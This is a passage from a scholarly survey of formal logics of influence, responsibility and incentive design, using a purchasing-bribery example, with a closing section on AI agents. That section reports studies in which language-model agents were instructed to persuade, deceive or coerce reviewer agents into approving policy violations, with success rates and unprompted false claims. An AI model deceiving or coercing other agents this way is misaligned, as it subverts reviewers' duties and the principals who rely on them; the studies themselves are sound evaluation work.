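Lorini and Sartor (2015), in *Influence and Responsibility*, start from influence instead. They analyze a kind of responsibility that an agent bears because it causes a "primary violation" by another agent. They present this as the core of what legal systems call indirect, secondary or accomplice responsibility. The following formula is a reconstruction from their 2014 operators and the violation markers, not their own notation:

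[i sinfl j]v_j ∧ X rat_j

The first part means that i's choice guarantees that every rational choice j has next will break a norm, and that this was not bound to happen whatever i did. The second means that j then chooses rationally, so the violation occurs. Replacing X rat_j with Xv_j would make the formula too broad. After a promise of 4 for ordering from B, j might misread a form and order from a third supplier with a worse quote than either. That would break the company's rule, but the promise wouldn't have led j to do it.

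| What i does | Does j break the rule? | Is i responsible for the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| secretly promises 4, and j orders from B | yes | yes |
| secretly promises 1, and j orders from A | no | no, because there is no breach |
| promises 4 to a buyer who would order from B whatever i did | yes | no, because i's promise changed nothing |
| promises 4 as the company's authorized auditor, and j orders from B | yes | yes, though i breaks no norm |

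The auditor's case shows that an agent can be responsible for a violation without being at fault for it. The auditor led j to break the rule and can be asked to explain why, but had a good reason.

English criminal law holds people liable as secondary parties if they knowingly aid, abet, counsel or procure someone else's crime. Like the formula, it requires a violation by another person. But it is broader in one way, because someone can aid a crime without changing anyone's mind. A friend who lends a burglar a ladder has helped with the burglary, even if the burglar would have got in without it. Strong influence is closer to procuring a crime than to aiding one.

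The law is also narrower than the formula because it requires knowledge. Suppose the company raises j's spending limit, j's orders become large enough that suppliers start offering kickbacks, and j begins to take them. If raising the limit was enough to make taking kickbacks j's rational choice, the company is responsible for the violation under the formula. But the company is the victim, and it would be absurd to treat it as j's accomplice.

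If someone tricks an innocent person into committing the act that makes up a crime, criminal lawyers usually treat the trickster as the offender, not an accomplice. The conscientious buyer is in a similar position to the innocent person. The wording of the company's rule about quotes determines whether there is a primary violation for the salesman to have caused.

### What the influencer knew and intended

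The company that raises a spending limit and the salesman who pays for an order differ in what they know and what they want. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) distinguishes three grounds of responsibility, each with an active form for contributions and a passive form for omissions. Kpost_i again describes what i knows given the choice it is making, and G_i describes what i intends.

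| Ground | Contribution to p | Omission to prevent p |
|---|---|---|
| causal | [i stit]p | p ∧ ¬[i stit]¬p |
| informational | Kpost_i[i stit]p | p ∧ Kpost_i¬[i stit]¬p |
| motivational | G_i[i stit]p | p ∧ G_i¬[i stit]¬p |

The formula for the causal form of omission is equivalent to p alone. Whatever an agent sees to is true, so if p is true, i is not seeing to ¬p. Every agent is therefore passively responsible for everything that happens. Adding ◇[i stit]¬p would limit this responsibility to agents that could have prevented p. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's definition of blame avoids the problem because it combines these formulas with an obligation, and on their account an agent can always ensure what it ought to ensure.

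They then define four degrees of blame. Suppose the company's manager ought to announce a fine for disloyal orders but fails to.

| Degree of blame | Does the manager know about the failure? | Does the manager intend it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowest | no | no | believes that the announcement went out |
| low | no | yes | cancels the announcement but isn't sure that this worked |
| middle | yes | no | is busy with other work |
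| highest | yes | yes | holds the announcement back on purpose |

The middle of this ranking is debatable. A manager who tries to keep buyers from learning about the fine seems worse than one who is merely busy, even if the first isn't sure the attempt worked. It might be better to leave these two degrees unranked.

An influencer never sees to another agent's violation, so the active formulas have to apply to the influence. Suppose that i both aims at the order and knows that the order will be a breach:

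G_i[i sinfl j]b ∧ Kpost_i X□([j dstit]b → v_j)

This formula fits the corrupt salesman but not the company that raises the spending limit, because the company doesn't aim at a disloyal order, even if it expects some buyers to misuse the money. The auditor may also satisfy the formula if the test requires j to place the order, so the formula still needs v_i, or an exception for authorized tests, to describe an accomplice.

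### Influence that an agent could have used

An agent may also be responsible for not influencing another agent. In 2021 Lorini and Sartor analyzed this case with conditional values. Each value has a condition and a result to be achieved, if the value is positive, or avoided, if it is negative. A value is active when its condition holds. In their analysis, agent i controls j if i can influence j on all the active values, and i is responsible if it doesn't use this control, unless it served more important values instead.

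For a single active value that calls for p, and leaving the exception aside, the core of their definition can be written in the notation used so far as

◇[i infl j]p ∧ ¬[i infl j]p

Agent i could have influenced j towards p but did not. For a negative value, p is the absence of what should be avoided.

Their example is an online platform on which tagging fake news competes with stopping malware and hate speech. To illustrate the definition with invented details, suppose the platform's operator, i, sets the rewards for a moderation program, j. In any hour the program can either tag fake news or scan for both malware and hate speech, and it does whichever the operator rewards. Stopping malware and hate speech matters more than tagging fake news.

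| What is on the platform | What the operator rewards | What goes wrong | Is the operator responsible for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | scanning | fake news stays untagged | no, because more important values were at stake |
| fake news only | scanning | fake news stays untagged | yes, because the other two values are not active |
| all three | tagging | malware and hate speech get through | yes, because tagging matters less |
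| all three | nothing, and the program stays idle | everything gets through | yes, since it could at least have had the program scan |

"Able to influence j on all the active values" can mean on each value separately or on all of them at once. In the first row, the operator can get the program either to tag or to scan, but not to do both. If control required influencing the program on all the values at once, the operator would have no control whenever values compete, and the exception would be pointless. So the definition has to concern each value separately.

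The exception also leaves a problem with ties. Suppose the platform contains only fake news and an equally important nuisance, and the program can deal with only one of them. If only a *more* important value can excuse the operator, it is responsible whichever it chooses. One solution is to excuse i whenever none of its alternatives would have served a more important set of values. But this shouldn't excuse an operator that caused the shortage of computing power. If it could have paid last month for enough to do both jobs, it may still be responsible for that earlier choice.

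### When the influencee does the right thing by chance

In the text of their 2021 account, Lorini and Sartor assign responsibility when the influencee *fails*, but their formula requires only that the influencer did not exert the influence. A small change to the purchasing case shows the difference. A salesman has already promised 2 to j for ordering from B, so both orders are worth 5 to j. The company's manager, i, wants j to order from A and can promise a bonus of 1 for doing so.

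```
                                 +-- h1: j orders from A  (6, rational)
         +-- m1: i promises 1 ---+
         |                       +-- h2: j orders from B  (5)
moment m +
         |                       +-- h3: j orders from A  (5, rational)
         +-- m2: i stays quiet --+
                                 +-- h4: j orders from B  (5, rational)
```

Suppose that on history h3 the manager, i, stays quiet, and j, who is indifferent, tosses a coin and orders from A. Since i could have influenced j to order from A, ◇[i infl j]a is true. But staying quiet left j with two rational choices, so [i infl j]a is false. The formula therefore makes i responsible on h3, although j did what the company wanted. The exception doesn't apply, because i served no other value.

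The mismatch extends beyond this example, because whether i influences j depends only on i's choice, and whether i could have done so depends only on the moment. The formula therefore has the same truth value on h3 and h4, where i makes the same choice, and cannot express whether j fails.

The simplest repair is to add the failure:

◇[i infl j]p ∧ ¬[i infl j]p ∧ X¬p

| History | Original formula for a | Repaired formula for a |
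|---|---|---|
| h1: bonus, order to A | false | false |
| h2: bonus, order to B | false | false |
| h3: no bonus, order to A | true | false |
| h4: no bonus, order to B | true | true |

On h2, j orders from B by mistake, even though the bonus made A the better choice. Agent i exerted the influence it had, so i is not responsible for the wrong order under either formula.

One could instead add X¬[j dstit]p, so that i is responsible when *j* doesn't bring about p. The results in the table would be the same, but they would differ if i had a third option, placing the order directly with A. The order would then reach A without any deliberate act by j, and i would be responsible for j's failure to bring about p even though it did no harm. X¬p is suitable when the value concerns the outcome, and X¬[j dstit]p when it concerns j's own conduct, as when a trainee has to learn to place orders.

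The repaired formula makes manager i's responsibility depend on luck, since a coin decides whether i ends up on h3 or h4. Some people will object that i was equally careless either way, which the markers can also represent. If the company requires managers to counter suppliers' gifts, v_i is true on both h3 and h4, because i's violation depends only on i's choice. The original formula then reasonably describes the neglected opportunity, and the repaired formula describes responsibility for the lost order.

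### A duty to warn

Influence through beliefs often requires only that i pass on what it knows. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) defines an operator for agents that could have helped in this way. B_C^D φ is true when φ is true and the group C knew how the group D could have prevented it, meaning that D had some joint action that would have prevented φ in every situation C could not rule out.

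Naumov and Tao's example is the murder of Tatiana Tarasoff in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, had told a psychiatrist at the university's clinic that he meant to kill her. In their simplified model, the danger peaks in either October or November, and her parents can take her away in one of those months. The university knows that the danger will peak in October, but the parents don't.

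| Who might have known how someone could prevent the death | Did they know? |
|---|---|
| Poddar, about his own actions | yes, by not attacking |
| the parents, about their own actions | no, because they didn't know which month to choose |
| the university, about the parents' actions | yes, by taking her away in October |

Her parents took the university to court, and the case reached the California Supreme Court, which decided it in 1976. Under its ruling, a therapist who recognizes that a patient is a serious danger to someone, or who ought to recognize it by the standards of the profession, has to take reasonable care to protect that person. Doing so can mean warning the person or the police.

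As a definition of a duty to warn, the operator is too broad. Everyone in the model, including the parents, knows that Poddar could prevent the death by not attacking. So B_C^D φ is true when D is Poddar and C is anyone at all, but nobody had a duty to inform Poddar that he could refrain from murder. A warning only makes sense if D lacks the knowledge itself:

B_C^D φ ∧ ¬B_D^D φ

This holds for the university with respect to the parents, but for no one with respect to Poddar. It still doesn't require that the university could reach the parents, or that they would have listened. In the example, the university has knowledge but no actions of its own. The 2021 definition of control requires the ability to influence, so the two accounts complement each other. An agent has both the knowledge and the ability to influence if it knows how j could avoid a disaster and can make that choice rational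 for j by telling j about it.

Even both together are not enough to create a duty. If they were, B's salesman would have to tell j about A's price cuts. The court based the therapist's obligation partly on professional standards, and a logic has to include separate norms for such roles.

Naumov and Tao also let C pool its members' knowledge. If one employee knows about a threat and another knows when it will be carried out, the pair counts as knowing how to prevent it, even if they have never spoken. Any larger group that includes them counts as well. Naumov and Tao therefore describe four ways of restricting blame to minimal groups, and say that the choice among them depends on the situation. One blames the smallest group that knew how *anybody* could have prevented the outcome. In the Tarasoff model, this clears the university, because it takes no special information to know that Poddar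 could have refrained.

### Whether the influencee answers for less

The formulas give no reason to hold j less responsible for a violation when i is also responsible for it. They don't divide a fixed quantity of responsibility, and a bribe does not make v_j any less true. Jiang and Naumov give a case in which two agents are each responsible for an entire outcome. Two factories each hold 10 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg will kill the fish in a river. If both dump their stock, each could have saved the fish by holding back, so each is counterfactually responsible for killing them.

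The *way* i influenced j can reduce j's blame. A conscientious buyer who orders from B because of a lie about A's price has an excuse, but it would have the same excuse if it had relied on an innocent misprint in A's catalogue, where no one else is to blame. The excuse comes from j's situation and is no stronger when somebody caused that situation. A buyer who takes a bribe has no excuse, even though others also did wrong. Compensation works differently, because the company can recover its loss only once. If the disloyal order cost it 100 and the salesman pays 60, j owes at most 40.

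Psychologists have tested how people assign responsibility in such cases. In *Responsibility for influencing others*, Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu ran three experiments with 50 participants each. In the first, five club members voted on a proposal, and some could see another member's vote. The second replaced the voters with gears in a toy, and in the third, some voters got advice from a mentor beforehand. Participants rated each contributor's responsibility for the outcome from 0 to 10.

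| Role | Visible votes | Gears | Advice from a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| influencer, aware of its influence | 8.34 | – | 8.29 |
| influencer, unaware of it | 7.90 | 8.43 | – |
| influenced by another | 8.17 | 7.15 | 7.14 |
| independent | 7.57 | 6.73 | 7.32 |

Participants rated influencers as more responsible than independent contributors in all three experiments. They rated those who were influenced as more responsible than independent contributors in the first two experiments and less responsible in the third. Neither of these differences persisted when Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a model that let the effects vary between participants, and neither did the effect of awareness in the first experiment. So there is fairly good evidence that people hold influencers more responsible, but little evidence that they hold the influenced less responsible.

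These ratings also concern votes and gears, not wrongdoing, and someone might credit a mentor for a successful vote without excusing a bribed buyer. Hu and colleagues leave open how people judge an influencer that chooses not to use its influence, but they note that earlier studies found blame for omissions, especially when the person had a duty to act.

### Chains of three agents

Suppose that i promises a broker, k, a fee if B gets the order, and that k then pays j to order from B. The reconstruction for two agents extends to this case:

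[i infl k][k infl j]v_j ∧ X rat_k ∧ XX rat_j

Agent i influences k to influence j towards a violation, and both k and j then choose rationally. (This version uses plain influence. To require that i made a difference, one would also have to add an alternative for i that would not have led to the violation.)

| What happens after i's promise | Whose violations must i answer for? |
|---|---|
| k pays j, and j orders from B | k's and j's |
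| k offers j money, and j refuses it by mistake | k's, since offering a bribe already breaks a norm |
| k does nothing | neither, though i may have broken a norm by making the promise |

Responsibility doesn't decrease as the chain gets longer. Suppose each link works nine times in ten. Before anyone acts, the chance that i's plan succeeds is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a longer chain would lower it further. This chance matters for judging how dangerous the plan was. But once j has ordered from B because of the payment, both links have worked, and i led to the result just as much as if it had paid j directly.

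Agent i's responsibility for the means can weaken along the chain. Suppose that k can get the order either by paying j or by threatening to damage j's van, and that both are rational for k. Whichever k chooses, j's rational choice is B. So i influences k to get the disloyal order, but it doesn't influence k to make a threat, because k could rationally have paid instead. If k makes the threat, then under the formulas i is responsible for the order, but only k is responsible for the threat. An influencer that pays for results without asking about methods can therefore avoid responsibility for the methods used. To prevent this, a norm could make i responsible for every method that its promise left rational for k.

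Jiang and Naumov study a different problem with chains. Sometimes nobody passes the test of counterfactual responsibility. Three factories, A, B and C, each hold 20 kg of pollutant, and 15 kg still kills the fish. They decide in that order, and each knows what the earlier ones did. Suppose A holds back and B dumps. B could not have guaranteed the fish's survival, because C might have dumped anyway, and by the time C decides, B has already dumped enough to kill the fish. So no factory is counterfactually responsible.

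But if B had held back, C would have been responsible for any deaths. Jiang and Naumov therefore call B second-order responsible, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible at the first order. If A dumps, nobody is responsible at the second order either, and A is responsible at the third. Jiang and Naumov prove that when n agents each act once, in sequence, someone is always responsible at some order up to n. The main alternative is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the harm, here B and C together, but Jiang and Naumov object that this can lead to a "circle of blame".

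This puzzle depends partly on the test for responsibility. B's dumping guaranteed that the fish would die, which is a good reason to hold B responsible. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) holds an agent responsible for an outcome if the agent either saw to it or could have prevented it. Under that broader test, two-agent games leave no gap in responsibility unless the outcome was inevitable from the start, though games with more agents can still leave one.

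A freely committed violation leaves no such gap, because the agent that commits it could have chosen otherwise. In the chain with the broker, j is responsible at the first order, and i and k are also responsible. A gap becomes likely when nobody gave j a duty. In Jiang and Naumov's example from academic publishing, a reviewer who neglects an assigned paper is responsible for the missing review. If the programme committee chair never assigned the paper, the chair is responsible at the second order. If the chair is ill and nobody has appointed a replacement, there is a gap at the second order too. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* traces many first-order gaps to managers who don't assign tasks in an accountable way, and second-order gaps to leaders who don't define the managers' roles.

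The purchasing company could create the same gap by having no rule about quotes. Agent j would then break no norm by ordering from B for money, so under the 2015 account, i would have caused no primary violation. Whoever was supposed to write the rule would be accountable for the gap.

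## What can be computed: checking influence and designing incentives

A computer can help test the company's rule about quotes in two ways. Model checking takes a full description of the purchasing case and checks whether a formula such as [i infl j]b is true there. Satisfiability checking takes only some formulas and searches for a possible case in which they are all true. It could show that a set of rules contradicts itself, or that a principle has a counterexample.

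Both are hard in standard STIT logic. Herzig and colleagues collect the known results on satisfiability. With two or more agents and no operators for time, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can verify in exponential time. Adding "next" and "until" makes it 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about four billion steps at n = 5 and 18 billion billion at n = 6. If the language also covers what groups of agents see to, no algorithm can solve the problem in every case.

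Model checking avoids the search for a model but requires one as input. A standard STIT model is usually infinite, because it contains every history and histories never end.

### Describing a model by who controls and attempts what

Herzig and colleagues replace the tree with a short list of facts about one starting state. Besides ordinary facts, the list contains entries of the form "i controls p" and "i attempts to change p". A fixed rule then generates the rest of the history. If an agent both controls a fact and attempts to change it, the fact flips at the next step and the attempt ends. Otherwise, the fact stays as it was. An attempt that fails continues.

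Entries can also refer to other entries. An agent can control whether it attempts something later, or whether another agent controls something. Without this nesting, no new attempts could arise after the start, and the model could describe only one step of change.

The other histories come from varying the attempts. To check whether i sees to p, the computer holds i's current effective attempts fixed, varies what everyone else attempts, and tests whether p is true each time.

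The purchasing case fits this format. Suppose that i controls whether a payment is on offer, and that j controls which supplier a draft order names and can decide later to change it. The draft names A at first, and i is about to make its offer. Agent j wants the draft to name B if the offer stands, and A otherwise. The computer has to consider what j might do while i makes the offer:

| What j does at the first step | Draft after one step | Draft after two steps | Is j rational at the second step? |
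|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | A | A | no |
| switches the draft to B | B | B | yes |
| decides to switch it at the next step | A | B | yes |
| does both of these | B | B | yes |

Whenever j is rational at the second step, it deliberately sees to it that the draft names B afterwards, so i influences j towards B. The case has the same structure as Herzig and colleagues' heating and window example.

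They prove that model checking in this framework is PSPACE-complete. The memory needed grows only polynomially with the input, because the computer can check the alternatives one at a time and reuse the same memory. The running time may still be exponential, since twenty independent attempts already give more than a million combinations. The result covers formulas about facts, time and agency that don't mention control or attempts directly. It therefore applies when j's preferences concern the next state, as they do here, but not to the version in which they list the conditions for attempting each action.

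The framework does not include norms, but it can express simple ones. If the company forbids drafts that name B, we can define v_j as "at the next step, the draft names B". As long as j alone controls the draft, whether v_j is true depends only on j's choice, as the earlier axiom for violation markers requires. The formula for "conforming breaks a norm" then contains only operators that the PSPACE result covers.

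Nested control also allows a more direct kind of power than influence. In Herzig and colleagues' version of the *Odyssey*, the sirens control whether Ulysses tries to swim to their island. He gives up control over whether he goes there by having himself tied to the mast. The sirens still make him try, but he stays on the ship. Their power doesn't depend on his preferences, so the condition "if rational" doesn't apply.

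### Checking permissions in an explicit model

Shi gives a faster method for the four operators that separate permission to ensure an outcome from permission to leave it possible. The model lists every state, the actions open to each agent there, which of those actions are permitted, and where each combination of actions can lead. The running time is at most proportional to the length of the formula times the size of this list.

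That doesn't show that permission is easier to check than influence, because this result and the PSPACE result measure difficulty against inputs of very different sizes. The list can be enormous, since ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions in every state. Herzig and colleagues' descriptions are far more compact, since twenty facts can describe over a million states.

Shi's algorithm could also check influence if the model had a second set of marks for rational actions. "Every rational action of j ensures p" is the negation of "some rational action of j leaves it possible that p is false". The second statement has the same form as Shi's weak permission to admit, with "rational" in place of "permitted". The algorithm would test this second statement in every state that i's action could lead to, and would also test whether p could still fail there.

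### Finding incentives for two buyers

Model checking takes the incentives as given. More often, a company has a norm and needs rewards or penalties that make it rational to comply. Hyland (2026), in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, studies this problem, building on the taxes that Michael Wooldridge and colleagues introduced for Boolean games. In a Boolean game, each agent sets some true-or-false variables, has a goal stated as a formula, and bears costs that depend on everyone's settings. Agents put their goals first and costs second, so if j's goal is for B to get the order, no fine can make j order from A.

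Suppose instead that the company has two buyers, j and k, who care only about their payoffs and order at the same time. Ordering from A is worth 5 to each buyer if both do it, but 4 to a buyer who does it alone and has to handle the paperwork without help. Ordering from B is worth 3 to each buyer, and B adds a bonus of 3 for each if both order from it. In each cell, j's payoff comes first.

| | k orders from A | k orders from B |
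|---|---|---|
| **j orders from A** | 5, 5 | 4, 3 |
| **j orders from B** | 3, 4 | 6, 6 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no agent can gain by switching alone. Leaving aside random choices, this game has two equilibria, one where both buyers order from A and one where both order from B. The company requires orders from A, so only the first follows the norm.

A fine of 3 for each order from B changes the game:

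| | k orders from A | k orders from B |
|---|---|---|
| **j orders from A** | 5, 5 | 4, 0 |
| **j orders from B** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

If both order from B, each now gets 3 and could get 4 by switching, so the equilibrium that breaks the norm is gone. A fine of exactly 2 would not remove it, because each buyer would get 4 either way and have no reason to switch.

Hyland's method for Boolean games finds suitable payments systematically. The designer offers a contract that pays each agent according to the variables the designer can observe. Here the manager, i, observes both orders. Each agent's cost is 6 minus its payoff, so the highest cost is 3. The method then works as follows.

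1. List the outcomes that break the norm and would be equilibria if there were no costs. The buyers have no goals apart from costs, so this includes all three outcomes with an order from B.
2. For each listed outcome, find an agent that a contract could lead to switch. The switch must not make the agent give up a goal it has achieved. The designer must also be able to observe the difference, unless the agent already prefers to switch.
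3. Draw an arrow for each switch. If both order from B, let j switch to A. If only one buyer orders from B, let that buyer switch.
4. Check that no loop of arrows consists of switches by a single agent. Such an agent would have to prefer each outcome to the one before and end up where it started.
5. Set the payments so that each switch brings the agent at least 4 more than staying put. This is one more than the highest cost, so it outweighs any difference in costs.

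The resulting contract pays 4 to j whenever j orders from A, and 4 to k if both buyers order from A. If both order from B, j can now raise its payoff from 6 to 8 by switching to A. If only one buyer orders from B, that buyer can go from 3 to 9 by switching. The only remaining equilibrium is for both to order from A, where each gets 9.

The contract works, but it costs the company 8. A payment of 3 to j for ordering from A would be enough, because j would then order from A whatever k did, and k would do best to follow. The fine costs nothing once both buyers comply. Hyland's method establishes that a suitable contract exists but doesn't look for the cheapest one. Hyland leaves the case of a designer that wants to save money for later work.

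The theorem behind the method also seems slightly too strict when the designer can't observe everything. Suppose a single buyer saves 1 by switching from B to A and the manager can't see its orders. The buyer will switch without any contract. But the theorem treats a switch between outcomes that look alike to the designer as a loop by one agent, so it implies that nothing can rule out an order from B. This problem doesn't arise when the designer observes every variable.

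### How hard the design problem is

A designer can look for incentives under which *some* equilibrium satisfies the norm, or for incentives under which an equilibrium exists and *every* equilibrium satisfies the norm. The first requirement is weaker and of little use to the company here, because the original game already has an equilibrium that satisfies the norm.

In Boolean games, the weaker problem asks whether there is a contract and an outcome such that no agent benefits from switching. The stronger one asks whether there is a contract such that, for every outcome that breaks the norm, some agent benefits from switching. The extra alternation between "every" and "some" makes the stronger problem harder. Hyland shows that the weaker problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ and the stronger one for Σ₃ᵖ, a class one level higher that researchers believe to be larger. Wooldridge and colleagues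 had placed the stronger problem at the lower level when the designer observes everything. Hyland corrects this and reports that they have confirmed the error.

Hyland also covers concurrent games, in which agents act at the same time in each of infinitely many rounds. Their goals can concern the whole course of play, such as "never crash" or "eventually deliver the parts".

| Type of game and incentive | Some equilibrium satisfies the norm | Every equilibrium satisfies the norm |
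|---|---|---|
| one-shot Boolean game | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₃ᵖ-complete |
| repeated game, goals first and then average costs | 2EXPTIME-complete | exact complexity open |
| repeated game, goals met to a degree, fixed incentives | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| repeated game, goals met to a degree, incentives that respond to past play | 2EXPTIME-complete | between 2EXPTIME and 3EXPTIME |

In the last two rows, the "every" version can hold even if no equilibrium remains. Hyland points out that the complexity of checking given incentives in those games is doubly exponential only in the length of the goal formulas, which are usually short.

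Incentives that respond to past play can enforce norms that fixed ones can't. Suppose the buyers order every month forever and care about their long-run average payoff. Ordering from B twice and then from A forever yields the same average as never ordering from B. A fixed fine on each order from B doesn't change this, because two fines spread over infinitely many months average out to zero. Hyland's solution is to raise the agents' costs permanently after the first violation. A violation then lowers the average, so the norm "never order from B" becomes enforceable.

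### When the designer must follow norms too

A permanent penalty for one slip is harsh, so a company might forbid its manager to impose one. If the manager may fine each violation only once, and by a limited amount, no permitted scheme can make two early orders from B matter to buyers who care only about the long-run average. A manager who followed this norm could not enforce the one on the buyers.

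In the one-shot game, much depends on the exact rule for the manager. In each row, the manager may use only fines unless the rule also mentions rewards.

| Norm on the manager | A permitted scheme that works | Equilibria that remain under the best permitted scheme |
|---|---|---|
| none | fine each buyer 3 for ordering from B | both order from A |
| no fine above 2 | none | both order from A, or both from B |
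| no fines on k | fine j 3 for ordering from B | both order from A |
| no fines on k, and equal treatment of both buyers | none | both order from A, or both from B |
| no fine above 2, but rewards of up to 2 | fine j 2 for ordering from B and pay it 1 for ordering from A | both order from A |

The manager can change what k does even if k is protected from fines. Once j faces a fine of 3, ordering from A is better for j whatever k does, and k then does best to order from A too. This would still hold if the manager couldn't see k's orders. Hyland gives a similar example in which the designer wants to change player 2's choice but can observe only player 1's. The designer pays player 1 over 9 more for one choice than for the other, which makes player 1 switch, and player 2 then switches without being paid.

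Whether the manager *influences* k in such a case depends on which choices the modeler marks as rational. If both buyers face the fine, ordering from A is best for each whatever the other does, so the manager influences both. If only j faces it, k's best order still depends on j's, but DR-STIT doesn't allow an agent's rationality to depend on what another agent does at the same moment. A modeler who marks both of k's orders as rational will find that the manager influences only j. One who assumes that k knows about the fine and expects j to respond will mark only A as rational for k, and will find that the manager influences k too. Anyone writing a ban on "influencing k" would therefore need to specify which marking applies.

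With the violation markers, the manager's problem has a short statement. Let a_j and a_k mean that j and k order from A:

◇(¬v_i ∧ [i infl j]a_j ∧ [i infl k]a_k)

This is a weak permission to ensure that both buyers comply. It is stricter than requiring a good equilibrium, because each buyer must have reason to comply whatever the other does.

A designer can also change which actions agents have, rather than fine them. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) takes a logic of what groups of agents can achieve and adds operators that grant or remove actions. In its example, two robots carry an oxygen tank to Bob and should keep it off a warm balcony until they have reached him. The designer lets one robot turn right and stops the other from going left unless they are already in Bob's room. Checking the effect of given changes takes polynomial time. Deciding whether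 some set of changes up to a given size achieves a goal is NP-complete, so a proposed solution is quick to verify but may be hard to find.

In the purchasing game, the manager could stop j from ordering from B, and k would then do best to order from A. But this would leave j only one option, so it would be prevention, not influence. Galimullin and colleagues show that their removals can represent "social laws", which forbid actions by making them unavailable. An agent can't break such a law, so there are no violations for a violation marker to record.

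### Which parts have published results

Hyland's framework for goals met to a degree allows some limits on the designer. It specifies which variables the designer may change and assumes a finite set of possible incentives. In one example, a regulator taxes two firms that pollute a river, and the regulator's goal formula requires that the water stay clean and that neither tax ever be negative. A cap on fines could go into the formula in the same way. But the "every equilibrium" version doesn't require an equilibrium to remain, so a forbidden scheme that left none would pass the test. Leaving forbidden incentives out of the set is safer than ruling them out in the formula.

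For Boolean games, restricting contracts to a simple list of permitted payments shouldn't make the problem harder in the worst case. An algorithm can guess a contract, check it against the list, and then examine the outcomes as before. Hyland's proofs don't directly cover this version, because they rely on contracts that the list might forbid.

These limits concern the amount and form of an incentive. None of these works gives a complexity result for a designer whose permissions depend on whom the incentive influences and what it leads them to do. The manager can check a rule such as "no fine above 2" just by looking at the fine, but checking "don't lead any buyer to break a duty" requires working out how the buyers will respond.

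## Norms on influence among AI agents

When the buyers are AI agents, researchers can test how they respond by putting a language model in a role like j's, sending it an offer, a threat or a lie, and counting how often it gives way.

### Persuasion, deception and threats between agents

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested how well AI agents persuade, deceive and coerce one another. One agent, the influencer, tried to move another in five settings:

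- A compliance agent checks a proposal against a data-protection policy.
- A code reviewer checks software that contains a hidden flaw.
- A methodology reviewer checks a research report against the plan its authors had registered.
- Two personal assistants agree on a meeting time for their users.
- Two research agents share a forum, and one tries to draw the other into an unproductive line of research.

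In the three review settings, the reviewer had grounds to reject every request, so any influencer that succeeded led the reviewer to break its own policy. In the scheduling setting, an assistant could give up its preferred time without breaking any duty.

Smith and colleagues paired six influencer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6, with three target models in the first four settings. They ran each scenario 100 times per condition. In the comparison runs, the influencer received no instruction to use undue influence. The approval columns below show the percentage-point change in approval relative to those runs, averaged over the three review settings.

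| Method | Change in approvals, all runs | Change in approvals, only runs where the influencer did as instructed | Influencer got its preferred meeting time | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| persuasion | +18.9 | +17.7 | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| deception | +31.2 | +35.5 | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| coercion | +5.7 | +15.0 | 53.5% | 44.7% |

In the comparison runs, the influencer got its preferred meeting time only 2.7% of the time. With the research agents, Smith and colleagues tested only persuasion, and the target changed direction 21 percentage points more often.

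The comparison slightly favors the influencers because they could keep trying after a rejection, while a comparison run ended at the reviewer's first decision. Part of the increase may therefore come from the reviewer having more chances to approve. The methods also overlapped, since 57% of the persuasion runs in the review settings contained a false claim even though the instructions forbade false claims.

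Smith and colleagues gave the influencer in the coercion runs tools that could impose costs on the reviewer or put a named person at risk of harm. They don't consider this arrangement especially realistic for high-stakes uses. The results therefore show what agents can do when somebody instructs and equips them to threaten, not how often they would threaten unprompted. Some agents still refused, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined in 95% of its coercion runs in the reviews, which is one reason the two approval figures for coercion differ so much.

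It is also unclear whether the threats worked *as threats*. On Nozick's account, a coerced agent acts partly to avoid the threatened consequence. But no reviewer that approved a request after a threat gave the threat as its reason. Almost all of these approvals came in the reviewer's first reply or after the influencer had also argued its case. When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and usually added that it had no bearing on their decision. The arguments may have persuaded the reviewers, or may have given them a respectable way to give in to the threats.

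### Contracts, inducements and habits

Payments between agents have clearer effects. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play games in which each player does better by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The models consistently defected in the unmodified games.

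One remedy was a contract that moved payoffs between the players. Suppose a player who defects alone must pay the other 1.5. If the other player cooperates, cooperating now yields 2 and defecting yields 1.5. If the other player defects, cooperating yields 1.5 and defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better either way. If j has already signed and i's signature brings the contract into force, i influences j, in the sense defined earlier, to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues tested four kinds of mechanism and found that the most effective were contracts and mediators, to which players can hand over their decision.

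These side payments break no duty to a principal, so they are not bribes. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to testing a bribe. Nine models estimated account balances for a fictional human auditor. Someone then disputed the estimate without offering evidence. In some runs, the auditor's superior also hinted at a promotion for the auditor, or the client's finance chief hinted at a job. Other runs replaced the hint with a neutral sentence of about the same length.

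The hints made the models less compliant. They moved their estimate in the requested direction in 52 of 1,484 runs with a hint, compared with 194 of 1,484 with the neutral sentence. When the hint came from the client, they escalated to a more senior person in 611 of 742 runs, compared with 40 of 742 with the neutral sentence. Their responses to the superior's hint of promotion varied more. The three GPT-6 models escalated in 72% of those runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did.

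A payoff table cannot explain this. Adding the benefit makes the requested choice more attractive if j values it, and otherwise changes nothing. The hint seems to have worked as evidence that something was wrong with the request. But it was only a hint, it came from a supposed human, and the benefit would have gone to the auditor, not the model. An agent might respond differently if another agent offered it something its operator had trained it to pursue.

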